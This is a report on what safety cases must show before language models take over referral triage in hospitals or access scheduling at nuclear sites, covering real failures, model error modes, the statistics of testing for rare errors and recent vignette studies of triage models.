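# Assurance requirements for language models in safety-critical information flows: clinical referral triage and nuclear site access

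## Referral triage, site access scheduling and what a safety case must show

Hospitals and nuclear sites depend on people who read text and pass on a decision. A nurse reads a referral letter and marks the patient as urgent. A scheduler reads a revised work plan and moves a crew to another room or another day. Each holds a processing role in an information flow, which is the path text takes from its source, through the people or software that process it, to someone who acts on it. Large language models, which are programs that can generate, sort, summarise and rewrite text, can now produce much of the written output of such a role. Where an error can injure or kill, an organisation has to show that the arrangement is safe enough before it lets a model take over the role. Safety assurance is the work of deciding what the organisation has to show and what sort of evidence is sufficient.

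Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, posed the problem with two examples: triaging patients for post-operative care from hospital referral letters, and updating site access schedules for work crews in nuclear facilities. The paper is a December 2025 preprint by three researchers at the University of York and one at Bradford Royal Infirmary. They give two reasons for replacing the people in these roles, that there are too few of them or that the process is too complex, either of which can hold up the flow. Most of the paper concerns a different case, risk assessment before an anaesthetic, and it does not describe either flow step by step. Inquests, public inquiries and regulators' reports supply that detail, mostly for occasions when a flow failed.

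### From referral letter to appointment

In most health systems, a patient can see a hospital specialist only through a referral, often a letter from a general practitioner (GP), and much of it is free text. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, report that the specialist's team reads the letters by hand and ranks patients by urgency, within the limits of available appointments. The work is slow, and clinical judgment varies between readers. A clerk then uses the urgency grade to set an appointment date, and the hospital writes back to the GP and the patient. The Health and Disability Commissioner (2015), New Zealand's watchdog for patients' rights, examined a health board that took 26 days to triage and grade a referral and send a reply. In its standard letter, the board told patients that a specialist had graded and accepted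 the referral, that an appointment would follow "in due course", and that they should see their GP if anything changed, since the GP could ask for a review. For post-operative care, the letter comes from within a hospital, but the steps are much the same.

The writer of the referral has seen the patient, but the reader who grades its urgency has not. A clerk and a clinic then act on that grade. Under-triage means grading a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means grading it as more urgent. Over-triage mostly wastes time and money, though in a full clinic moving one patient up pushes another back. Under-triage is the typical dangerous error, meaning one that can lead to harm.

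Downgrading a referral is nonetheless a routine part of triage. The Southern Trust's *Downgraded Red Flag Referrals*, a table of figures from one health trust in Northern Ireland, lists 1,819 downgraded suspected-cancer ("red flag") referrals for 2020 and 3,284 for 2023. The table doesn't show how many of those decisions were right, though most may well have been. A model that imitated the trust's triagers would have to downgrade thousands of patients a year, and the records don't distinguish wrong downgrades from right ones.

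A GP's referral letter for a man with rectal bleeding might mention his weight loss only once, between the list of medicines and a note about his prostate. In a decision on one such patient, the Health and Disability Commissioner counted weight loss, reduced appetite and tenesmus (a constant feeling of needing to empty the bowel) among the red-flag symptoms, which raise a suspicion of serious disease. If the reader misses the weight loss and grades the referral as routine, an urgent patient is placed in the routine queue. This is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm. The man has not yet been harmed, but the clerk books from the grade, the hospital writes to tell him that a specialist has assessed his referral, and he waits. In a New Zealand case that Scoop reported, a woman in her 40s who had rectal cancer and three months of bowel changes waited 18 weeks for a colonoscopy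 because of human error in processing her referral.

An error of this kind can go uncorrected despite several later chances to catch it. Mark Simpson, aged 59, saw his GP about chest pain in May 2025, and the GP referred him urgently to cardiology for an appointment in about six to eight weeks. According to the coroner's report (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Mark Simpson*), a consultant cardiologist who was not fully trained in the process triaged the referral in a way that caused confusion, and the hospital came to treat it as routine. Deka Chambers' *Coroner’s safety report sent to Secretary of State and Royal College* (2026) adds that the hospital then wrote to him with an appointment date of around April 2026. Some months after the referral, he rang 111, the NHS advice line, to report about seven hours of chest pain, but nobody recorded the content of the call in his GP notes. He died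 of acute heart failure.

Coroners cannot always determine whether an earlier appointment would have saved a particular patient. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Richard Moss* concerns a man who died more than ten weeks after seeing his GP, while his referral to a chest pain clinic was still waiting for action. The coroner could not determine that the outcome would have been different with an earlier appointment. Harm caused by losing a referral's urgency is therefore hard to count, so a low count of proven harms is weak evidence that a triage process is safe.

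The shortage of staff that Clegg and colleagues mention has affected triage before. BBC News' *Urology inquiry* reports evidence to a public inquiry that a consultant in the Southern Trust had left almost 800 referrals untriaged. Of those patients, 24 were later upgraded to red flag, and another five received a late cancer diagnosis. The consultant had told an investigation that in 2015 and 2016 he "didn't have the time to triage". When the inquiry published its final report in June 2026, its chair blamed weak governance, poor oversight and ineffective escalation (Aiken PR, 2026). Cases like this make automation attractive, because these referrals received no triage at all and software could have graded every letter on arrival, even if imperfectly.

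### From work plan to a crew in a room

A nuclear site's access schedule sets which crew may enter which area, and when. Planners write and revise the order of jobs, radiation protection staff measure dose rates and open or close rooms, and maintenance teams report when a job is late or finished. Someone reads all this and updates the schedule, which crew leaders and staff at the access points then follow. Sites differ in how they divide this work. Some rooms have further entry requirements. In France, a person may enter a "red" area only with the plant management's authorisation and after an analysis of the expected dose. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive, holds the record of an employee who entered the area beneath a reactor vessel without the authorisation or the analysis.

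Conditions at a nuclear site can change within hours. *Strahlenschutzbericht 2009* (2011), the annual radiation protection report of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, describes an unexpected escape of radioactive iodine into rooms at the Gösgen plant on the evening of 12 June 2009. The operator closed the containment for about four hours, then let people back in for limited periods, and adjusted the time limit two days later. The report also describes a case that summer in which a plant cleared a worker for an area whose conditions then changed.

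On 3 August 2009, the reactor at the Beznau nuclear plant was down for maintenance. Two jobs that day affected the chamber under the reactor vessel: installing equipment there for a pressure test, and pulling the core instruments' guide tubes out of the vessel from another room. The dose rate near the tubes can exceed 1 sievert an hour, so nobody may be on the chamber's level while the tubes are moving, and radiation protection staff release the area only once they are in their shielding. The planners realised late how long a sealing job would take and moved the tube removal forward from the time in the circulated outage plan. Nobody told the radiation protection worker at the chamber. Measurements the day before had given 1.5 millisieverts an hour, as expected. He measured again shortly before the installation, found nothing unusual and cleared the chamber for entry.

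Then the first tubes came out while a worker was still installing lamps under the vessel. The dose rate rose to about 1.5 sieverts an hour, a thousand times the earlier reading. At that rate a person reaches the Swiss annual limit of 20 millisieverts in 48 seconds. A radiation protection coordinator who had since arrived recognised the situation and ordered the worker out. He also told the radiation protection worker to measure the dose rate at the entrance, and that worker went in to measure it without using his instrument's telescopic extension. The two workers received 37.8 and 25.4 millisieverts. (According to the operator's notice, which Nuclear Engineering International reprinted, both were installing lamps, but the regulator's account is fuller.) The dosimeter's dose-rate alarm was set at 1 millisievert an hour, below the normal level in the chamber, so it sounded continuously and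 drowned out the separate alarm for accumulated dose.

Each piece of information in this flow was correct when someone produced it. The survey was accurate, the clearance followed from the survey, and the new time for the tubes solved a real planning problem. The hazard came from their combination, and a reader could have seen it from the paperwork only by knowing that a job in one room changes the radiation in another. Software that updated the schedule would have to make that link every time.

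### The checks that nobody wrote down

People in processing roles also catch errors that their job descriptions don't ask them to catch. A booking clerk may notice that the same patient's name has come in twice in a month, or ring a practice because a letter refers to a blood test that nobody enclosed. A scheduler may know from a conversation over lunch that the scaffolders are running late. Engineers who write a specification from the job description will leave these checks out. Such people also look after more than the grade, and even a perfectly accurate grading model would not have helped the patient in a case that NZ Doctor (2024) published. A cardiology department accepted her semi-urgent heart scan as "Priority 1" four days after the referral, and the hospital was then slow to act on it, although her GP referred her more than once.

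Clegg and colleagues describe informal protection of this sort in their anaesthetic case. Bleomycin, a cancer drug, can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely, so the high oxygen levels used in a general anaesthetic may cause severe and often fatal damage years later. Hospitals usually treat the anaesthetist's assessment on the morning of surgery as the main check, but pre-operative nurses, surgeons and oncologists act as safety nets because any of them may notice the old treatment in the record. Staff used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes, whereas in an electronic record the warning is one of many flags.

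When a model replaces one of these people, the specified task continues but the informal checking stops, and accuracy figures for the task will not show the loss. The loss can be hard to measure, because few people record a near miss that a clerk fixed with a phone call. Informal protection also has risks. The coordinator at Beznau ended one overexposure, but his next instruction led to another. Still, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that partial automation has so far assumed human oversight as a central safeguard, and that designers have often built systems around it. They add that oversight can be weak even where people stay, for instance where staff do not feel safe to disagree with the software.

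### How a language model works and goes wrong

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the preceding text. To produce an answer, the software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats. It grades a referral in the same way. Training may well have made "urgent" the likely continuation of a letter that mentions weight loss, but the procedure contains no rule about weight loss that somebody could inspect.

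The software usually picks partly at random among the likely pieces of text, so the same letter can get different grades on different runs. Clegg and colleagues note that outputs can vary more where the model has seen little similar text in training, which is normal for the private vocabulary of one hospital or power station. A model can also produce what researchers call hallucinations, which are false statements written as fluently as true ones, such as a test result that is not in the letter or a clearance that nobody gave. Clegg and colleagues cite a 2025 NASA memorandum for the underlying reason, which is that the training process includes no concept of truth.

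Omissions, where relevant information in the source is missing from the output, are harder to spot, because a summary that leaves out the weight loss reads just as well as one that includes it. Clegg and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved. The only way they know to check for omissions is for a person to compare the output with the source by hand, which is much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

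Outputs also depend on wording. In the York prototype, a model rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as SpO2, one of several names for the same quantity in the patient records, and Clegg and colleagues ask what evidence could show that a later step would recognise every variant. They had to shorten the instructions for most of their simulated specialists because long ones distracted the models from their task. Referral letters and radiation surveys contain many numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations, and Clegg and colleagues cite work on medical text in which these appeared disproportionately often in faulty chains of reasoning.

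Local rules may be particularly difficult for models to follow. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether text was safe. The models could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned in training. Judging text is quite different from triage, but a site rule that differs from common practice would put a model in a similar position, so nobody should assume that writing the rule into the instructions is enough.

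Finally, behaviour can change with a new version. A hospital that rents a model may have to move to a successor when the supplier retires the old one, and its existing test results will be for the old version. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that different models gave contrasting judgments on the same input. This is only weak evidence about version changes, because the paper compared different models rather than successive versions of one, and again the task was judging safety. Models have improved quickly, so a fault rate measured on last year's model may well overstate the rate in this year's, though it may also understate the rate on a task that nobody tested.

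### Safety cases, and why matching people is not enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Habli and colleagues take this definition from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56. They trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals, and the operator, who knows the plant, must argue that it meets them. The more critical and novel the system, the more detailed the argument should be. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 highlighted how safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible rather than because there is conclusive evidence that they work.

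The stated use and setting matter a great deal for language models because developers build them for no particular use. Clegg and colleagues say that by "safer" they mean that someone has grounds to trust a model with a given task in a given context, not that the model itself has a quality such as resistance to misuse. In their view, generic benchmarks carry no weight in most safety-critical contexts, so a high score on a medical examination would be little evidence of how well a model handles one hospital's referral letters.

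An obvious standard would be parity, which means approving the model once it makes no more errors than the people it replaces. This has some merit because those people are far from perfect, patients are already exposed to their errors, and a stricter standard may leave 800 letters unread. Researchers on triage software also tend to compare their results with human performance. Lim Fung and colleagues included only studies with such a comparison in their review, and seven of the ten reported high accuracy against manual triage.

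Clegg and colleagues hold that parity is not sufficient, because a model also makes errors that people do not make, and someone has to be able to detect and handle those too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse and a model each misgrade 10 letters in 1,000. The nurse's ten are mostly borderline cases, one grade out, and GPs who know the patients query some of them. The model's ten include two in which it dropped a symptom from a clear letter, and the clinic works from the model's summary, which gives no sign that anything is missing. The model therefore does more harm at the same error rate. Its blind spots also affect every letter in the hospital, while a nurse's affect only the letters she reads. The comparison also leaves out the mistakes by other people that the nurse corrects.

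Critical tasks may have no human baseline, because experienced staff do the work to a high standard and, as Clegg and colleagues point out, there may be little or no data on which errors occur or how severe they are. Severity also depends on where in a document the error falls, so two errors of the same type can have quite different consequences. Matching staff performance is best treated as a minimum. A model that does worse than staff is hard to justify unless no staff are available, and one that does equally well still makes its own kinds of error, which the safety case has to address.

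### Six claims

The safety case for either role can usefully be divided into six claims. This division is the report's own. It draws on the York work but is not taken from any standard.

1. The organisation has described the role, including its informal checks. For a triage nurse that covers the phone calls to GPs as well as the grades, and finding out about them takes time spent watching people work.
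2. It knows the hazards and has ranked errors by consequence. A missing middle name and a missing history of bleomycin are both omissions, and a count of omissions would treat them alike.
3. The rate of dangerous errors is below a stated bound, on inputs that represent what the model will meet in use. Overall accuracy cannot establish this. If 24 letters in 800 deserve a red flag, software that never raises one is right 97% of the time.
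4. Checks catch the errors that remain, and they fail independently of the model and of each other. When two checks fail together for the same reason, engineers speak of a common-cause failure. The second dose measurement at Beznau gave no extra protection, because it rested on the same out-of-date plan as the first. York's scoring scheme, in which one model compares the risk assessments of others, has a similar weakness: if all of them miss the bleomycin, the score stays high.
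5. The people who remain can do the reviewing that the design assigns to them. They need time, access to the source and the authority to overrule the software. Clegg and colleagues found that even with verbatim extracts from the patient record beside each summary, matching the two was not easy. And where a shortage of staff was the reason for bringing in the model, the same shortage limits the reviewing.
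6. The argument survives changes of model, data and use. A supplier's update, a new letter template or a second department that wants the same tool can each undo part of the evidence, and someone has to have the duty of noticing.

Strength on one claim can sometimes make up for weakness on another. If independent checks catch nearly everything, the organisation can tolerate a higher error rate from the model. But strength elsewhere cannot make up for a weak description of the role or a weak list of hazards, because an error that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the test cases and the checks.

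## How much testing a claim about rare errors needs

To test a claim that a triage model's dangerous errors stay below a stated rate, assessors can run the model on letters that experts have already graded and count the urgent ones it marks as routine. How strongly a count of zero supports the claim depends on how many urgent letters the test included, and for rare errors that number has to be large.

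### The limit after a clean test

Suppose the model misses a fraction p of urgent letters, and treat each letter as a separate toss of a weighted coin. The chance that the model grades one urgent letter correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it grades n of them correctly in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a miss rate of 10% it would still get through 20 letters without a miss about 12% of the time, so a clean run of 20 doesn't rule that rate out. Statisticians usually rule out only those rates at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

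p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model misses nothing in n test cases, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut that doctors call the rule of three. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Jovanovic and Zalenski recommended it for emergency medicine in 1997 because the standard approximations can fail when an event is rare or has not yet been observed. Twenty cases without a miss leave room for a true miss rate of up to about 14%, and 100 leave room for about 3%. To support a claim that the miss rate is below p, the number of cases needed without a miss is log 0.05 / log(1 − p), rounded up. A claim of under 1% needs 299 such cases, and a claim of under 0.1% needs 2,995.

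The 95% in such a claim means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that this particular model is good enough. Other confidence levels can be chosen. *SignalCount* (2026), which concerns a system for estimating how many documents match a description, uses 90%, at which 230 clean cases would support the 1% claim. At 99%, it would take 459.

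If the model does miss a letter or two, the limit becomes the rate at which so few misses, or fewer, would have a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson method, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to samples of language model output. The number of urgent letters needed rises quickly:

| Claimed miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
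|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A hospital that planned on 299 letters and found one miss could claim only a rate below about 1.6%. Even a decent model is likely to produce at least one miss in a test of that size. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. Allowing two misses in 628 letters raises its chance of passing to about 39%, while keeping the same 5% risk of passing a model that sits right at the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore fixes in advance both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. If a model is only somewhat better than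 the claim, this requires a test with many more cases than the minimum.

If a tester starts with 299 letters and continues to 473 when one miss turns up, a model with a true miss rate of 1% has two chances to pass. Its total chance of passing is about 7.6%, instead of the 5% that applies when either number is fixed in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a limit that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results. It limits the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, rather than the miss rate. This helps in judging whether the list of hazards is complete, which matters because a hospital can often plan for a known kind of failure. They tried the method on simulated data and on records of coding agents, and someone still has to decide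 when two failures count as the same kind.

### What the numbers mean for a referral service

In an invented example, a hospital receives 50,000 referrals a year, 5% of them urgent. The model grades each letter as urgent or routine, so it can under-triage only urgent letters, and routine letters add nothing to n. The hospital needs about 6,000 referrals, or six weeks' intake, to collect 299 urgent letters, and about 60,000, more than a year's intake, to collect 2,995.

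Experts would have to read every letter in the test, because the urgent ones that the existing triage missed are among the most useful. At three minutes a letter, that is 300 hours of reading for the 1% claim and 3,000 for the 0.1% claim. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the same problem in testing AI generally. Most test cases need a person to define the right answer or check the output, which the report says isn't practical on a large scale.

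The 1% claim is also weaker than it sounds, because at that miss rate the service would misgrade 25 of its 2,500 urgent patients a year. At 0.1%, it would misgrade two or three.

Overall accuracy hides this figure because it mixes the 2,500 urgent letters with 47,500 routine ones. Two models that each get 1,000 of the 50,000 letters wrong are both 98% accurate, but one might miss 25 urgent patients and raise 975 false alarms (routine letters marked as urgent), while the other misses 500 urgent patients and raises 500 false alarms.

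### Missed cases against false alarms

Many systems can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If a model estimates the probability s that a letter is urgent, someone has to choose the threshold above which letters go into the urgent queue. Let M be the harm of a miss and F the harm of a false alarm. The expected harm is s × M if the letter goes into the routine queue and (1 − s) × F if it goes into the urgent queue, so the urgent queue is better when s is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, so the service should treat even a letter with a 2% estimated chance of being urgent as urgent.

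That calculation depends on the scores being accurate probabilities. Adelard finds little evidence that an AI model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, and advises against relying on it in operation. It is safer to try several thresholds on one set of graded letters, count the misses and false alarms at each, and then fix the threshold. The test for the safety case should use different letters, because a threshold will look better than it is if it is tested on the same letters used to choose it.

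False alarms also become more harmful as they accumulate. If a low threshold sent 10% of the routine letters to the urgent queue, 4,750 patients would join the 2,500 who belong there, and people with cancer would wait longer. A model can instead pass uncertain letters to a nurse. *COIN* (2025) takes this approach to question answering, using the Clopper-Pearson limit to cap the error rate on the questions that a model does answer. In triage, only the urgent letters that the model classified would count towards n, and the nurse would need time to read the letters it passed on.

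For site access, the safer error is usually to keep people out. Adelard gives the example of a face recognition system that engineers tune towards refusing entry. A scheduling model could likewise keep a room closed whenever two jobs might interact, although refusing entry to a crew sent to repair a leak also has risks.

### Why language models strain the assumptions

The arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent, come in the same mix as in service, are run on one fixed model and prompt, and have correct answers to score against. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that conventional software reliability concepts still apply to language models, but that each of these conditions becomes harder to justify. He proposes that a claim should name the users, the unit of work, the severity of failure and the version. His example, with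 a made-up threshold, is a customer service model that a company accepts only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The company would need to test 119 conversations with no serious failures to meet that threshold.

Running the same letter many times is an easy way to produce a large n, but it breaks the assumption that the results are independent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, ran three small models on school maths problems in which they varied the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, and it made the same mistake run after run. Suppose a hospital ran 30 urgent letters ten times each and found no misses. If the model always gives the same result for the same letter, the 300 results provide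 only as much evidence as 30, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Repeated runs help to show how erratic a model is on a given letter. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that three or fewer runs per prompt can hide real differences in how often models fail under sustained use. A claim about the whole service, however, needs tests on many different letters.

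Errors on different letters may also be correlated, because letters from one practice share a template and a few authors, so a layout that causes errors will cause them repeatedly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Schedule updates are harder to treat as independent than letters, because each update starts from the schedule left by the previous one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a number of future independent tasks without failure, and excludes work in which one task depends on another through memory or tools. For a site schedule, a whole outage may be a more appropriate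 unit than a single update, but few sites have 299 outages to test on.

The mix of cases can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of model does. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If four-fifths of a service's cases were like the first set and the rest like the second, the model would get about 84% right. With the proportions reversed, it would get about 62% right. Similarly, a test made only of letters from a cancer clinic could give a general surgery department the wrong idea of how accurate the model would be on its own letters.

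Test cases chosen for their difficulty are good for finding faults, but they don't give a failure rate. A study of IBM software by Adams, which Zhao cites, found that about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those faults improves reliability less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. Testers of ordinary software can concentrate on boundary values because the software behaves predictably between them, but Adelard notes that AI models have shown defects far from any expected boundary.

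Testers can oversample the hard cases and then weight each result to match how often such cases occur in service. Kim and colleagues did this and cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. They had written the problems themselves, so they knew how often each number should appear. Nobody knows the equivalent frequencies for referral letters, and reweighting cannot account for a kind of letter that the sample leaves out.

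The claim also applies only to one version of one system, which according to Zhao includes the model, the prompt, the filters and any documents that the software retrieves. When the supplier updates the model, the new version has, strictly speaking, passed no cases. The service in the example would need 14 months to collect 2,995 new urgent letters, so it could never finish testing a model that was updated yearly. It can instead quickly rerun its archive of graded letters. But the archive becomes less useful as a test each time somebody adjusts the prompt after looking at the failures, because the system is then fitted to those letters. How much of the work a hospital or site must repeat after a change is partly for regulators to decide.

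The last assumption is that the reference standard, the answers used to score the model, is correct. These answers usually come from experts. If the scoring catches only 80% of the misses, 299 cases with no detected misses support a limit of 1.25%, and the hospital needs 373 to claim 1%. This correction works only if the 80% is known and the scoring is equally good on every kind of miss. If the experts overlook the same sign as the model, the miss isn't counted. Zhao points out that more data doesn't correct a judge's bias, and that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share.

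### Rates that no test can reach

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft and nuclear protection systems. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Such strict targets can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

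They also give a simple rule for estimating how long a system will keep running without a failure, for somebody who starts with no knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same rule, after 299 urgent letters without a miss, the chance of getting through the next year's 2,500 without one is 299 / 2,799, or about 11%.

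No triage service needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion, which at 2,500 urgent letters a year would mean one miss in 400,000 years. But testing language models becomes difficult at much higher failure rates, because test cases cost more and the systems change more often. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes about ten million runs if the tester samples inputs evenly.

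### Adding prior confidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a prior, a distribution describing how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results. But specifying a complete prior means assuming far more knowledge than anyone has, and an optimistic prior can lead to almost any conclusion.

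Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model misses no more than 0.1% of urgent letters, and wants to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1%. The least favourable prior assigns 80% probability to a miss rate of exactly 0.1% and 20% to a rate just above 1%, where an unacceptable model is most likely to pass. After n urgent letters with no misses, the odds that the model has the lower miss rate are 4 × (0.999 / 0.99)^n. They reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, at 173 letters instead of 299. With 90% prior confidence, 83 letters would be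 enough, and with 50% it would take 326.

If an assessor's only prior belief is 80% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, testing cannot make them more confident of that claim. The least favourable prior then places both the good and bad models at 1%, where no number of clean letters can distinguish them, so confidence stays at 80%. For the test to help, the assessor needs prior confidence in a rate lower than the one claimed.

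The method is also conservative only for the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst-case prior for one prediction is not the worst case for another, so an assessor who changes the claim has to redo the calculation. They add that small departures from independence can matter a good deal here too.

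For autonomous vehicles, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. That confidence needs a basis, and Salako and Muhammad list successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. Most of these give little support for confidence in a language model. Nobody can analyse a trained model as engineers analyse a short program, and Adelard doubts that following good development practice removes faults from AI components as it does from ordinary software. Successful operation at another hospital is better evidence if the letters are similar, as is a good record for the previous version if the update was small. Prior confidence of 80% in a miss rate of 0.1% would be hard to defend for a model new to triage.

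### Settling for a modest claim

Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish modest reliability, which is sometimes enough. They mention robotic surgery, where surgeons' own failures are common enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. A triage model with a proven miss rate below 1% might also reduce the risk in a service that leaves hundreds of referrals unread.

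Where testing can't show that errors are rare enough, other protections have to make up the difference. Adelard concludes that, because nobody can currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional technology, the safety argument for a nuclear site has to rely on the wider system's ability to tolerate the component's failures, or to detect and recover from them. In referral triage, if a nurse's second look catches nine in ten of the model's misses, a 1% miss rate falls to 0.1%, and two or three patients are misgraded instead of 25. This assumes that the nurse does as well on the letters the model gets wrong as on any others.

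The nurse's 90% catch rate also needs evidence. By the same formula, she would have to catch 29 misses out of 29 to show that her rate is at least 90%. If one letter in 20 is urgent and one urgent letter in 100 is missed, the hospital would have to process about 58,000 letters to collect 29 misses, nearly as many as for testing the 0.1% claim directly. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side. Showing that two of them almost never fail together requires measuring how often they do, which takes as much testing as the original target. A hospital can shorten the work by planting errors for the nurse to find, but it will have few real misses to model them on, and planted errors may be easier to spot.

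## Tests on written and past referrals

Researchers test language models on triage mainly with invented cases, called vignettes, or with real patients' hospital records. The models grade or sort the cases, and the researchers compare the results with doctors' decisions. Recent vignette tests contain between 20 and 100 cases, too few to support even a claim that a model misses under 1% of urgent letters. They can still show what kinds of error the models make and how far doctors agree on the right answer.

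### Invented cases

Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, compared 23 models on 20 invented GP referral letters to an Australian rheumatology clinic. Four rheumatologists separately graded every letter on a scale from emergency (seen within a day) to routine (within 12 months), then agreed on a consensus. For eight letters, they accepted either of two neighbouring grades. Each model graded each letter three times, and a letter counted as correct if at least two grades matched the consensus. The best models got 18 of the 20 right. Some models still under-triaged patients, including some that did well overall.

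Roberts ran the whole test with a short prompt and then with a longer one. The longer prompt included instructions to choose the longest wait that would not risk death or organ damage, to ignore pain and distress, and to follow a list of example conditions for most of the grades. It helped the weaker models most. The standard deviation in accuracy between models fell from about 12 percentage points to about 5, and more expensive models no longer did better than cheap ones. A hospital may therefore not need the most expensive model. But a prompt like this also sets triage policy, so clinicians would have to approve it.

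A score of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between 68% and 99%. It is also the best result among 23 models. If all 23 had a true accuracy of 80%, about five on average would get 18 or more right by luck. The two-out-of-three rule also hides some unreliability. A model that gives the right grade in two runs out of three gets full marks for that letter, but a service that ran it once would misgrade the patient a third of the time.

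In *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 100 vignettes about problems of the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets. Two surgeons had sorted the vignettes into four categories, from review within two days to review within a year. The models chose the surgeons' category in 24% to 41% of cases. The paper reports that most errors were over-triage and that the models under-triaged 2% to 8% of cases.

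Other figures in the same paper contradict this. Its results for telling urgent from non-urgent referrals are consistent with a set of 71 urgent vignettes, of which the best model called 17 non-urgent and the worst 34. Each of these is an under-triage, so the under-triage rate must be at least 17%. Somebody may have swapped two labels. Until a correction appears, the paper is good evidence that the models often disagreed with the surgeons, but not of whether they tended to over-triage or under-triage.

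*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 questions in Chinese, phrased as a patient might ask them. Half described emergencies. Each model answered every question three times, giving 900 answers. Depending on the model, 2.7% to 8.7% of answers recommended less urgent care than the experts' reference level, and 2.7% to 10.7% recommended more urgent care. The three answers agreed on the level of care for 78% to 96% of questions.

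Four of the six models recommended emergency care in every run for all 25 emergencies. This is encouraging, but with only 25 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, and repeating runs on the same cases doesn't lower that limit.

Two urologists also rated the rest of each answer and found a dangerous error in 28 of the 900. In one vignette, a man's retracted foreskin had been stuck for four hours and the tissue was turning purple. Kimi and DeepSeek correctly sent him to the emergency department, but they added detailed instructions for pushing the foreskin back himself, which the urologists judged unsafe. Those answers still count as correct when scored only for triage accuracy. DeepSeek tied for the second-highest accuracy and had the most dangerous errors, eight in 150 answers, although the differences between models in dangerous errors could be due to chance.

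### Real records

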